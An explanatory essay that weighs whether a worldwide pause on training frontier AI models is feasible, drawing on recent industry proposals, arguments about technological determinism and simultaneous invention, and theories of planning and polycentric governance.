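# Is a Global Pause on Frontier AI Development Feasible?

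## What would a global pause on frontier AI involve?

A global pause on frontier AI would be a temporary, worldwide stop to training AI models beyond a stated limit. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building the next ones. Under most proposals, people could keep using existing models. Researchers asked for a short pause in an open letter in March 2023, and the argument revived in 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower progress.

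### How companies make a frontier model

A developer fills a data centre with AI chips, connects them so that they can share one large calculation, and uses them to train a model. The model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Engineers measure the computing work, called compute, in arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the chips process a vast collection of text and adjust the model's weights step by step so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor, since a system that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Pachocki argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence this fairly simple process produces. Small gains in prediction go with large gains in ability. On OpenAI's scale,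 where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). Models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants, among other things.

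Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer whatever a user has typed. Training takes far more computing than answering any one question. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips.

A pause could in principle stop training and leave inference alone, but the two overlap. Reinforcement learning needs a model to produce huge numbers of attempts, and producing an attempt is inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count it as inference in their scheme for auditing how companies use their chips. Finished models also do a growing share of the engineering and research behind their successors, as Anthropic described in *When AI builds itself*. If AI systems came to do all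 of that work, with each generation building the next, the result would be recursive self-improvement, a prospect that motivated many of the 2026 calls to slow down.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish three powers governments might need: restricting training, restricting post-training (later stages such as reinforcement learning) and restricting inference. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, rules about training matter much less, and governments would have to control who runs the model and for what purpose.

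Few organisations can build frontier models. The research group Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, all American, as the best-resourced frontier developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models and reusing methods that American companies have already proved. Fithian says that the whole of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Even so, the five American companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. More organisations own large numbers of chips than build frontier models, so a pause would have to account for the chips as well as the developers.

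### What people mean by a pause

The smallest form of pause is one company's decision to halt some of its own work. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. It wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks but continued the rest of its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland suspects the figure is a little low. Delaying one activity for six weeks may gain very little time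 if the company's other research continues.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose a pause triggered by a failed test. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and other developers would be told, so that they could stop work on similar models. They would all resume only after analysing the problem and meeting set safety thresholds. During the pause, developers would also hold back the failed model and others like it, keep related research unpublished, and restrict access to similar models already on the market. Customers could therefore lose tools they already use, which most other proposals avoid.

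Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause, which differ in who decides. Each company could act alone under public pressure, the companies could bind themselves by agreement, they could rely on a shared auditor, or the law could compel them. Alaga and Schuett leave open the hardest detail, which is how bad a result must be before it counts as a failure.

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 resembles this scheme but uses a measurement of progress instead of a danger test. Companies would adopt common limits based on the pretraining score and other measures. They would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan points out that the pretraining score does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could presumably stay within a limit based only on that score while continuing to improve its models through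 reinforcement learning.

A speed limit, which people in the industry now call pacing, slows progress without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), states in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), offers legislators a concrete version in which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A government agency could extend the wait, and training would continue during it. Lifland's median estimate, with wide uncertainty, is that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

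Dean and Larsen would slow development by moving compute away from capabilities research. In their hypothetical example, that research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51%. ChinaTalk does not count merely withholding a finished model from the public as pacing, because the company keeps building in the meantime.

A national ban is imposed by one government and applies only as far as that government's authority extends. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. Development would resume only if China proved determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. The US Commerce Department imposed a narrower national halt in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable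 models, an episode that the Australian Institute of International Affairs discusses in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and it noted that the vulnerability at issue could already be reproduced in rival systems. The order stopped the use of existing models, whereas most pause advocates want to stop the training of new ones.

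Under an international treaty, states would jointly agree to stop training beyond the limit on all their territory. The researchers whom Nautilus interviewed have worked out a ten-year version between the United States and China, in which factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the researchers, says they study only the case in which both countries want to pause as long as each can be confident that the other is pausing too. Other advocates insist that a treaty cover more countries. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* presents a draft treaty based on the premise that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would threaten everyone no matter where it was built.

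### When a decision is central

A decision to pause is central if one rule binds every actor able to break it, whether or not a single body issues the rule. The United States and China could make such a decision without a treaty or a world authority if each wrote the same limit into domestic law and enforced it separately, provided that between them they controlled every developer able to exceed it. A convention ratified by 150 states but not the United States would not be a central decision, because it would not bind American developers.

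Many countries would barely be involved in a pause. *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026), a commentary from the National University of Singapore, acknowledges that Singapore and its neighbours are not frontier developers and that the debate about a pause is not theirs to drive. A pause could work without their signatures as long as nobody moved a training run to a data centre there.

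The number of actors a pause must bind also depends on its length. Suppose a six-month pause caps development at today's frontier. If ChinaTalk's estimate of the Chinese lag is right, Chinese companies would spend most of that time catching up to the cap, so a rule that bound only American developers would have nearly the same effect as a global one. A ten-year pause would have to bind China too, and very probably owners of compute who build nothing at the frontier now. Much of the disagreement about whether a pause "needs China" comes from people having different lengths of pause in mind.

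### Four questions that run together

In disputes about whether a pause is possible, people mix up at least four questions: whether the parties would agree to one, whether each could check that the others were complying, whether it would last long enough to be useful, and whether it would be wise.

Amodei's second essay shows how easily the feasibility of a pause is confused with its desirability. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and building AI safely is possible. The last two reasons bear only on whether a pause would be wise. The first is a good reason not to stop alone, but it counts against a joint pause only on the assumption that authoritarian states would carry on, which is the point in dispute.

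Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, sees little hope at present that the United States and China will sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Their concern was largely with the means of carrying out a slowdown, including ways to verify it, rather than with whether governments would agree to one. But verification also affects agreement. In the plan that Holliday and Fithian describe, each government's willingness depends on its ability to verify what the other is doing. Better tools might therefore lead to an agreement that looks unlikely today.

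Feasibility here covers whether governments could agree to a pause, whether compliance could be checked, and how long the pause could last. Whether a pause is wise matters only where it affects one of these. For example, a government that thinks a pause is foolish will not agree to one.

People who think a joint pause could work point to the scale of frontier training. Training a frontier model takes a hundred thousand chips and several months. Only a few companies do it, nearly all of them in two countries, and their equipment comes from a supply chain that a handful of governments could close. Fithian compares cheating on that scale to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection rather than just the Mona Lisa. On this view, a pause requires two governments that each see it as in their interest and have instruments good enough to monitor each other, but it doesn't require trust or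 a world government. Supporters admit that the instruments are unfinished and the political will is missing, but they argue that both can change quickly. They also argue that the decision has to be joint because competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.

Their opponents think nobody is in charge of the AI industry. Investors, engineers, generals and ministers each respond to what the others are doing, and the Australian Institute's analysis describes the result as a distributed ecosystem "that no single regulator commands". Knowledge cannot be taken back once it has spread. A government can switch off one company's models, as the Commerce Department did, and find that a competitor's models can do the same things. Everyone involved knows that whoever stops gives an advantage to whoever does not. People who hold this view may still think regulation is useful,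 and the Australian analysis proposes using it to control AI's most dangerous uses rather than to stop AI. Some go further and accept technological determinism, the view that technology in general follows a course that human decisions cannot substantially change.

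## Is the course of technology fixed, whatever anyone decides?

Technological determinism covers claims of very different strength. Mild determinists hold that people will build every useful technology sooner or later. Stricter ones add that the inventions will come in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and the strictest believe that no decision can change even the timing by much. A pause is an attempt to change the timing, so the strictest claim, if true, would rule one out, but someone who accepts only the mild claim can consistently support one.

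The French thinker Jacques Ellul gave determinism one of its best-known forms in *The Technological Society* (1954). He wrote about "technique", meaning any method people use to get a result as efficiently as possible, in offices and armies as well as in workshops. He thought that once someone finds the most efficient method, nobody really chooses it, because anyone who refuses it falls behind. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described how people adjust their aims to the machinery they already have. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* reports that sociologists and historians objected to such determinist accounts because they rest on historical claims that the evidence does not support. Most academic specialists now think that society shapes technology, but politicians and AI executives still tend to describe AI as a force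 acting on society from outside. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History* (2026) is largely about that contrast.

The boldest recent defence of determinism comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who studied how governments could halt dangerous AI activities.) They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely settled which technologies humanity will develop and in what order, and that a company can only choose whether to hasten the full automation of work or leave it to others.

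### Simultaneous invention

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of a coming invention, for an almost identical design. The patent office entered Bell's application fifth that day and Gray's caveat thirty-ninth. Bell got the patent, but the companies behind the two men spent millions of dollars fighting over it until 1879, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention* gives other cases, including the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959.

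In *Are Inventions Inevitable*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. According to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for the years 1420 to 1901, and found five men with a claim to the steamboat and at least six with a claim to the electric railway. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. Robert Merton later stated the conditions more fully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He thought that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

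Bell and Gray designed telephones at the same time. According to this argument, that would have been unlikely if the invention had depended on Bell's particular genius. The knowledge and components available to both men in the 1870s must therefore explain the timing, and the world would have had a telephone at about the same date if Bell had died young. The legal scholar Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams arrive at almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often come from an accident or an error in an experiment.

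A list of simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person thought of. In *How common is independent discovery*, the economist Clancy gathers studies that tried to count both. From a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, Clancy infers that another researcher reached the result first on about 2.5% of projects. Structural biologists, who deposit their protein models in a shared database before publishing, duplicated one another's work on 2.9% of proteins. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of successful applications. If a researcher drops an average idea, and the chance of someone else publishing it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it in the next 20 years is between 54% and 67%.

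Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered. Biologists can often tell in advance which proteins will interest their colleagues, and many more groups work on those. The most popular cluster of proteins in one dataset attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the central parts of human knowledge are fairly robust against the loss of any one discoverer, but that the minor parts are not.

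Better AI models surely belong to the trunk, because everyone in the industry knows they would be valuable and several companies are building them by similar methods. So the determinists are probably right that no single AI company is indispensable, and an engineer who resigns from one on principle may well suspect that resigning made no difference.

But all the companies together might still be able to stop an advance that none of them could stop alone. Suppose five laboratories work separately on the same advance, and each has a 20% chance of reaching it in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If one laboratory stops, the chance only falls to 59%. If four stop, it falls to 20%, and the average wait grows from about a year and a half to five years. If all five stop, it falls to zero. These numbers are only an illustration, because real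 laboratories learn from one another and poach one another's staff, and a laboratory that carried on might speed up by hiring from the other four. But the example shows that an invention can depend on what the inventors do as a group even when each of them is replaceable. This is consistent with Merton's own conditions, one of which is that enough people are working on the problem, since a pause would take those people off it.

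The other prerequisites of AI also came from decisions. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that the compute needed for a model like GPT-4 only became available around 2020. They take OpenAI's training of GPT-4 two years later as a sign of how quickly invention follows once it is possible. But the chips existed because people had paid for them. *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize by Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, points out that Google chose to publish the design on which modern language models rest, that OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations, and that it released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes these choices brought general AI decades closer. That is hard to establish, since someone else might have made similar choices soon afterwards, but the history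 makes it difficult to treat the prerequisites as independent of human decisions.

### Societies that never met

Barnett and colleagues note how much the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common when Hernán Cortés arrived in the New World in 1519, though their civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids around public squares, and had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, a tax bureaucracy and a professional army. Writing also arose separately in several parts of the world. Similarly, vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus separately evolved eyes that work like a camera. If societies with no contact keep arriving at the same solutions, the argument goes, there is often only one efficient solution to find. Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, also claims that technologies on separate continents appeared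 in a set order, and takes this as evidence that history would produce roughly the same sequence if it ran again.

Some of the parallels are weaker than they look. Barnett and colleagues mention that both civilisations used the number zero, but Europeans had learned it from Indian mathematics by way of the Arab world. They also list the wheel among inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Even the Maya, who built paved causeways, one more than sixty miles long, did so without carts.

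The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas, which they loaded with goods but never harnessed. The wheelbarrow is the better argument, since the llamas lived in the Andes, far from the Maya roads. A determinist can still insist that something else was missing. Perhaps the ground was too rough, or porters were too cheap. But if the absence of an invention always counts as proof that a prerequisite was missing, no evidence could ever disprove the claim that inventions follow once their prerequisites exist.

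The order of inventions is also less fixed than Kelly suggests. The compiler of a "historical tech tree", a database of more than 1,550 technologies presented in Asterisk magazine, agrees that inventions depend on earlier ones. Weather forecasting, for example, needed the telegraph, because before it no message could travel faster than the weather. But the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built fully mechanical clocks, even though glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are older still. Potter suspects that such long delays may be common. In a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Potter cites the maser, the forerunner of the laser. The technology and science it required had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

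These gaps are evidence against a fixed timetable, but they don't show that anyone can control technology, since nobody decided to hold back the hourglass. History can be full of accidents and still be beyond anyone's power to direct. The missing Maya cart therefore gives supporters of a pause little more than a reason to distrust sweeping claims. People are also unlikely to overlook AI as they once overlooked the hourglass. And societies that never met are a poor guide to what rivals can do jointly, because they had no way to agree on anything.

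### Selection by competition

Ellul's view that those who refuse a technology fall behind leads to a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on several people having the same idea. States compete in war and trade, companies compete for customers, and better technology raises the odds of winning. As long as one competitor adopts it, the others will either adopt it too or lose. Eventually every remaining competitor has the technology, including those who would have preferred a world without it. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, proposes a version for whole societies, in which a higher level of technology increases a culture's or a state's chance of surviving economic and military conflict.

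Spain and the Aztecs illustrate this argument better than they illustrate convergence. Of the two, only Spain had ships that could cross the Atlantic, and within a few years it ruled the Aztecs, with a good deal of help from smallpox and local allies. Barnett and colleagues similarly think AI will bring such rapid economic growth that any nation choosing to do without it will quickly fall far behind.

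Selection only works where competitors differ. A state that trains more powerful models may gain an advantage over a rival that doesn't, but an agreement that bound every serious competitor would remove that difference. It is hard to know whether rivals would keep such an agreement, and the selection argument is no help here because one of its premises is that somebody will adopt the technology. Selection also takes time. Bertram writes only of chances, and a state that goes without a new technology for a few years doesn't usually disappear.

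Fear changes the course of technology much faster. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, in which the United States set out to build the bomb before Germany could. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. Technology and Society treats the letter as an example of how a warning about a technology can start a race to build it.

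The fear was reasonable, and gambling on German inaction would have been reckless. But the Americans pursued their programme because of a belief about a rival that they had no reliable way to check. Governments that think AI is unstoppable are in a similar position. Each will build because it expects its rivals to, and will then see their building as confirmation. To that extent, believing that AI is unstoppable can make it so, and better information about rivals would weaken that belief.

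### Technologies with no substitute

People have held some technologies back. The United States, for example, nearly stopped building nuclear power stations. Barnett and colleagues think this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at nearly the same price. They argue that a proper test of whether people can hold a technology back should look at technologies with unique capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which are vastly more powerful than any conventional alternative. Many countries built and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit their spread.

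They accept that the worldwide halt to human cloning looks like a genuine exception, but they don't think it shows much, because even a fully developed cloning technology would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning a human became feasible. They therefore claim that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, which is a narrower claim than the image of the stream implies.

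They think AI fits that description better than anything else, because a machine could in principle perform any task. In their example, a person cleaning a room with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be there, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They argue that tools that assist people will lose to systems that replace people, so companies will build the replacements whatever anyone would prefer. Drago disputes this for the medium term, arguing that tools that assist people will have more customers and may improve faster.

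The distinction between technologies with and without substitutes probably explains much of the difference between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The other cases in the essay are less convincing as tests of joint restraint, because none was an agreement among rivals to give up a technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press to control what people printed, and the failure that Barnett and colleagues cite is the spread of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century to keep an advantage over its competitors, who had strong reasons to smuggle the designs out. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In the British and American cases, one country tried to stop others from getting something they wanted.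 Encryption software also costs almost nothing to copy, while a frontier training run needs a hundred thousand chips.

One of Drago's two complaints about the narrower claim is that it cannot be falsified. If countries develop a technology, a defender of the claim can say it offered a decisive advantage, and if they hold it back, the defender can say the advantage wasn't decisive or that not enough time has passed. The complaint is fair to the essay as written, which never sets a deadline or defines a decisive advantage independently of what happened. It is less damaging to the idea itself, because someone could list in advance the technologies that promise a large and quick advantage, then check whether the states able to build them ever jointly held one back for ten years. That test might show the claim is false.

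Drago also objects that people can create substitutes. For a long time nothing could compete with coal and oil. Governments subsidised renewable energy while it was still uneconomic, costs fell as production grew, and it now competes with fossil fuels on price. So whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on what people decided to fund twenty or thirty years earlier, and it would be wrong to treat the distinction between nuclear power and nuclear weapons as permanently fixed by physics.

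The example is a limited precedent for a pause, because governments steered energy by building something new while the world kept burning coal. Drago wants to steer AI the same way, by developing tools that help people do their jobs, powerful systems for narrow fields, and models that individuals own and control. These products might well satisfy a hospital or a law firm, but an army wants to be better equipped than the opposing army, so a substitute would satisfy it only if the other side had nothing better. Existing models would remain in use during a pause, and they would be an adequate substitute as long as no rival was training better ones.

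### "Eventually" and "within ten years"

The most exact form of the mild version of determinism is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which he discusses in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the conjecture, as long as scientific and technological work in general does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns broad capabilities rather than particular devices, and it sets no date.

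Such a claim implies little about the near future. If a technology has a 1% chance of arriving in each year that research continues, the chance that it is still missing after *n* years is 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance is less than 1% after 500 years, so the technology is almost certain to come eventually, but it is about 90% after ten years. While companies keep training larger models, a more capable one is almost certain to arrive each year. A pause would have to lower that probability and keep it low for a few years, and the conjecture doesn't address whether anyone can do that. Bostrom did not treat the conjecture as a reason for resignation. He argued that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy that Drago defends under the name of differential technological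 development.

Even people who believe the course of technology is inevitable tend to leave its timing open. *Human Agency at Stake*, a reply to one of Mechanize's critics, agrees with the company that humanity will automate its work unless a catastrophe prevents it, but treats the speed, the location and who benefits as matters of choice. It mentions the first navigable submarine, which Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620, almost two centuries before anyone used such a vessel in combat.

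Barnett and colleagues also concede that the timing can change. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and allow that delay may be possible even for technologies with overwhelming advantages. The rest of their essay depends on this concession, since they urge readers to speed up automation to bring medical cures and abundance sooner, and end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago sees a contradiction, because people who thought their cause inevitable would have no need to work for it, but the position is consistent if the outcome is fixed and the date is not. However, if a single company can bring the date forward by enough to matter, it is hard to see why all the leading companies and their governments could not push it back.

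A pause could succeed even if much of determinism is true. Simultaneous invention could be the norm, isolated societies could converge, and the completion conjecture could hold. A permanent ban on superintelligence would require more, because either the conjecture would have to be false for that capability or research would have to stop altogether. A ten-year pause requires only one determinist claim to be false, which is that rivals can never jointly delay for that long a technology that promises each of them a large and quick advantage. The examples of the telephone and the Aztecs don't bear directly on that claim, so the evidence has to come from cases in which people tried to delay such a technology.

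Competition does make restraint harder, especially when a technology offers a large and fast advantage. A country that forgoes human cloning loses nothing to its neighbours next year, and one that closes its nuclear power stations can burn gas. A country that stopped training AI models while its rival continued could lose economic and military ground within months. It would bear that loss alone, although any reduction in danger would benefit everyone. If both stopped, each would still go without the benefits of better models, but neither would fall behind the other. The losses would also be uneven, since only the United States has a lead to lose.

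## If nobody can steer the whole system, can some things still be held back?

Someone can reject technological determinism and still doubt that a pause is possible. People's choices may shape technology even if no government or treaty body understands enough about those millions of separate choices to direct them. Economists and political theorists developed this argument against central planning long before language models existed.

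### What planners cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known version of the argument that nobody can steer a whole system. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that the facts a planner would need are scattered among separate people, in pieces that often contradict each other. A shipper knows which cargo boats are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which properties are free this week. Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that this local knowledge cannot reach a central office as statistics. Statisticians have to group things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may decide what someone should do. Prices let people adjust without having all the facts. When a source of tin fails, the price rises and tens of thousands of people use less tin, though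 hardly any of them know why.

If Hayek is right, no authority could direct all of AI towards a chosen result, such as the safest order of discoveries or the best division of chips between medicine and defence. Dean and Larsen's proposal to move compute out of capabilities research comes fairly close to that kind of planning, because an auditor would have to judge what thousands of employees are using their chips for. A flat limit on the size of training runs doesn't, because Hayek was writing about how to make the best use of resources, and people who only want to stop an activity don't need to know its best use. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he accepted laws that prohibit certain poisons or limit working hours. Economists still argue about whether he was right about whole economies (Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell wrote a direct reply to him), but the case for a pause doesn't depend on the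 answer.

The tin example is more awkward for supporters of a pause. If the leading companies stopped training, they would buy fewer chips and perhaps hire fewer engineers, so both would become cheaper. People elsewhere would take advantage of the lower prices, and no regulator would know in advance who they were. The companies might use the spare chips to serve customers, which would weaken the effect. Still, a pause that bound only today's developers could lower costs for their successors.

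In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examined central plans that governments did carry out. He describes how German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because they could count and harvest it easily. The first crop did well, but the second grew poorly in many places because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott found a similar pattern in Soviet collective farms and in Tanzania, where the government moved much of the rural population into villages in the 1970s. Officials simplified a place until they could measure it from the capital, and in doing so destroyed what had made it work, including much unwritten local skill.

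A compute threshold is a simplification of this kind. It counts operations, which an inspector can measure, and leaves out the quality of the data and training methods, which also affect what a model can do. Scott's cases suggest that people would adapt to whatever officials counted, and that the count would become a less reliable guide to capability each year. But his cases leave room for officials to stop some things. The worst disasters in the book came when states strong enough to ignore their people tried to rebuild an entire way of life. Scott advised planners to take small steps and prefer reversible ones. A temporary stop to training fits that advice quite well, but a pause that required governments to rebuild the chip industry would fit it less well.

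### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

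For AI, the dilemma means that governments would probably have to pause before they had proof of the danger. Waiting for proof is a problem because AI is becoming hard to remove. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that it is rapidly becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A pause on training would avoid the most expensive kind of reversal because it would leave AI systems already in use running. It would mainly disrupt the plans of companies and investors who have committed money to the next generation of models.

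A pause would do less to reduce ignorance about the effects of more capable models. Some of those effects will only become visible once somebody has built the models, so stopping development also cuts off a source of evidence. Researchers could use the time to study existing models, but nobody knows how much of what they learned would apply to later ones. Collingridge, who did not think control was hopeless, recommended choosing options that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. This favours a pause with a review date over an open-ended one.

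### Forbidding one activity

Preventing something usually takes less knowledge than bringing it about, which is what Hayek's planners and Scott's foresters were trying to do. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, observes that a person needs to understand much less about a car to stop it working than to make it run well. She adds that badly informed regulators slow things down every day, usually without meaning to, and that people who dislike genetic engineering have held it back without knowing how it works. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and whether the owners have linked them for one long calculation. They would not need to know what the model was for or which discovery it would have led to.

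A prohibition also doesn't always need a ruler. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had looked after for generations without dividing them up or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Villagers could check this by counting cows, without calculating how much grazing the mountain could bear. The official who fined offenders kept half the money.

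Ostrom later applied what she had learned to climate change. She favoured polycentric governance, in which many authorities of different sizes make their own rules, with no central authority. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009), she argued that a single global policy was unlikely to create enough trust among citizens and firms, and that leaving the problem to one governmental unit was a weak solution because of free riders. She wanted small and medium-sized units to try different policies, compare the results and monitor one another. Future Earth's *In the face of a looming climate crisis* recalls her warning that people who simply wait for "the big guys" to decide are in deep trouble. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* claims that polycentric systems have at least six advantages over central direction by national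 governments, including competition between decision-makers.

In AI, polycentric restraint might combine matching laws in the US and China, chip makers' conditions of sale, insurers' requirements and professional norms among researchers. Grace thinks that similar rules could develop independently in different countries, since any rational government should worry about losing power to automated systems. She also points out that people coordinate a great deal without treaties. For example, almost nobody eats sand, because few people want to, or goes out in Victorian dress, because it would look odd.

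Those last examples are weak evidence for a pause, since a person who still wears a top hat does no damage. Even Ostrom's cases differ from a pause, because partial success is still worth having there. An extra cow eats only a little more grass, and a country that keeps burning coal adds only its own share to the warming. Cutting emissions can also bring local benefits, and Future Earth notes that energy efficiency lowers bills and public transport cleans the air. With frontier AI, one developer that carries on might undo the restraint of all the others, and a city that banned large training runs would gain almost nothing. The climate record isn't very encouraging either. Bostrom judged in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that efforts to curb emissions had so far had little global effect.

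The small number of frontier developers makes AI easier to hold back. Törbel's villagers could monitor one another, and two governments and half a dozen companies might be able to do the same.

### Drawing the line

Törbel's rule worked partly because the villagers counted the animals that ate the grass. Compute is a less direct measure of danger. A commenter on the forum essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* suggested that compliance would be simple to verify if nobody built very advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The author agreed that this would be much easier to check than software, but replied that the danger begins at a level of capability, and that nobody can predict how much compute will reach it. Setting a ceiling on compute therefore means betting that capability will keep depending on compute roughly as it does now.

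Someone also has to lower the compute limit as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given model every year. After three years, a company that stayed within an unchanged limit could train a model that would originally have needed eight times as much compute. Whoever lowers the limit needs the legal authority to do so and enough technical knowledge to decide by how much. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals is a precedent for the legal authority, since it allows its parties to tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty.

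A limit can also be too strict, or remain in place after it is no longer needed. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a vaccine would have prevented. Grace uses the case to show that societies do hold back valuable technologies. It also supports her view that people need little understanding of a technology to obstruct it, but it shows that doing so can cause great harm.

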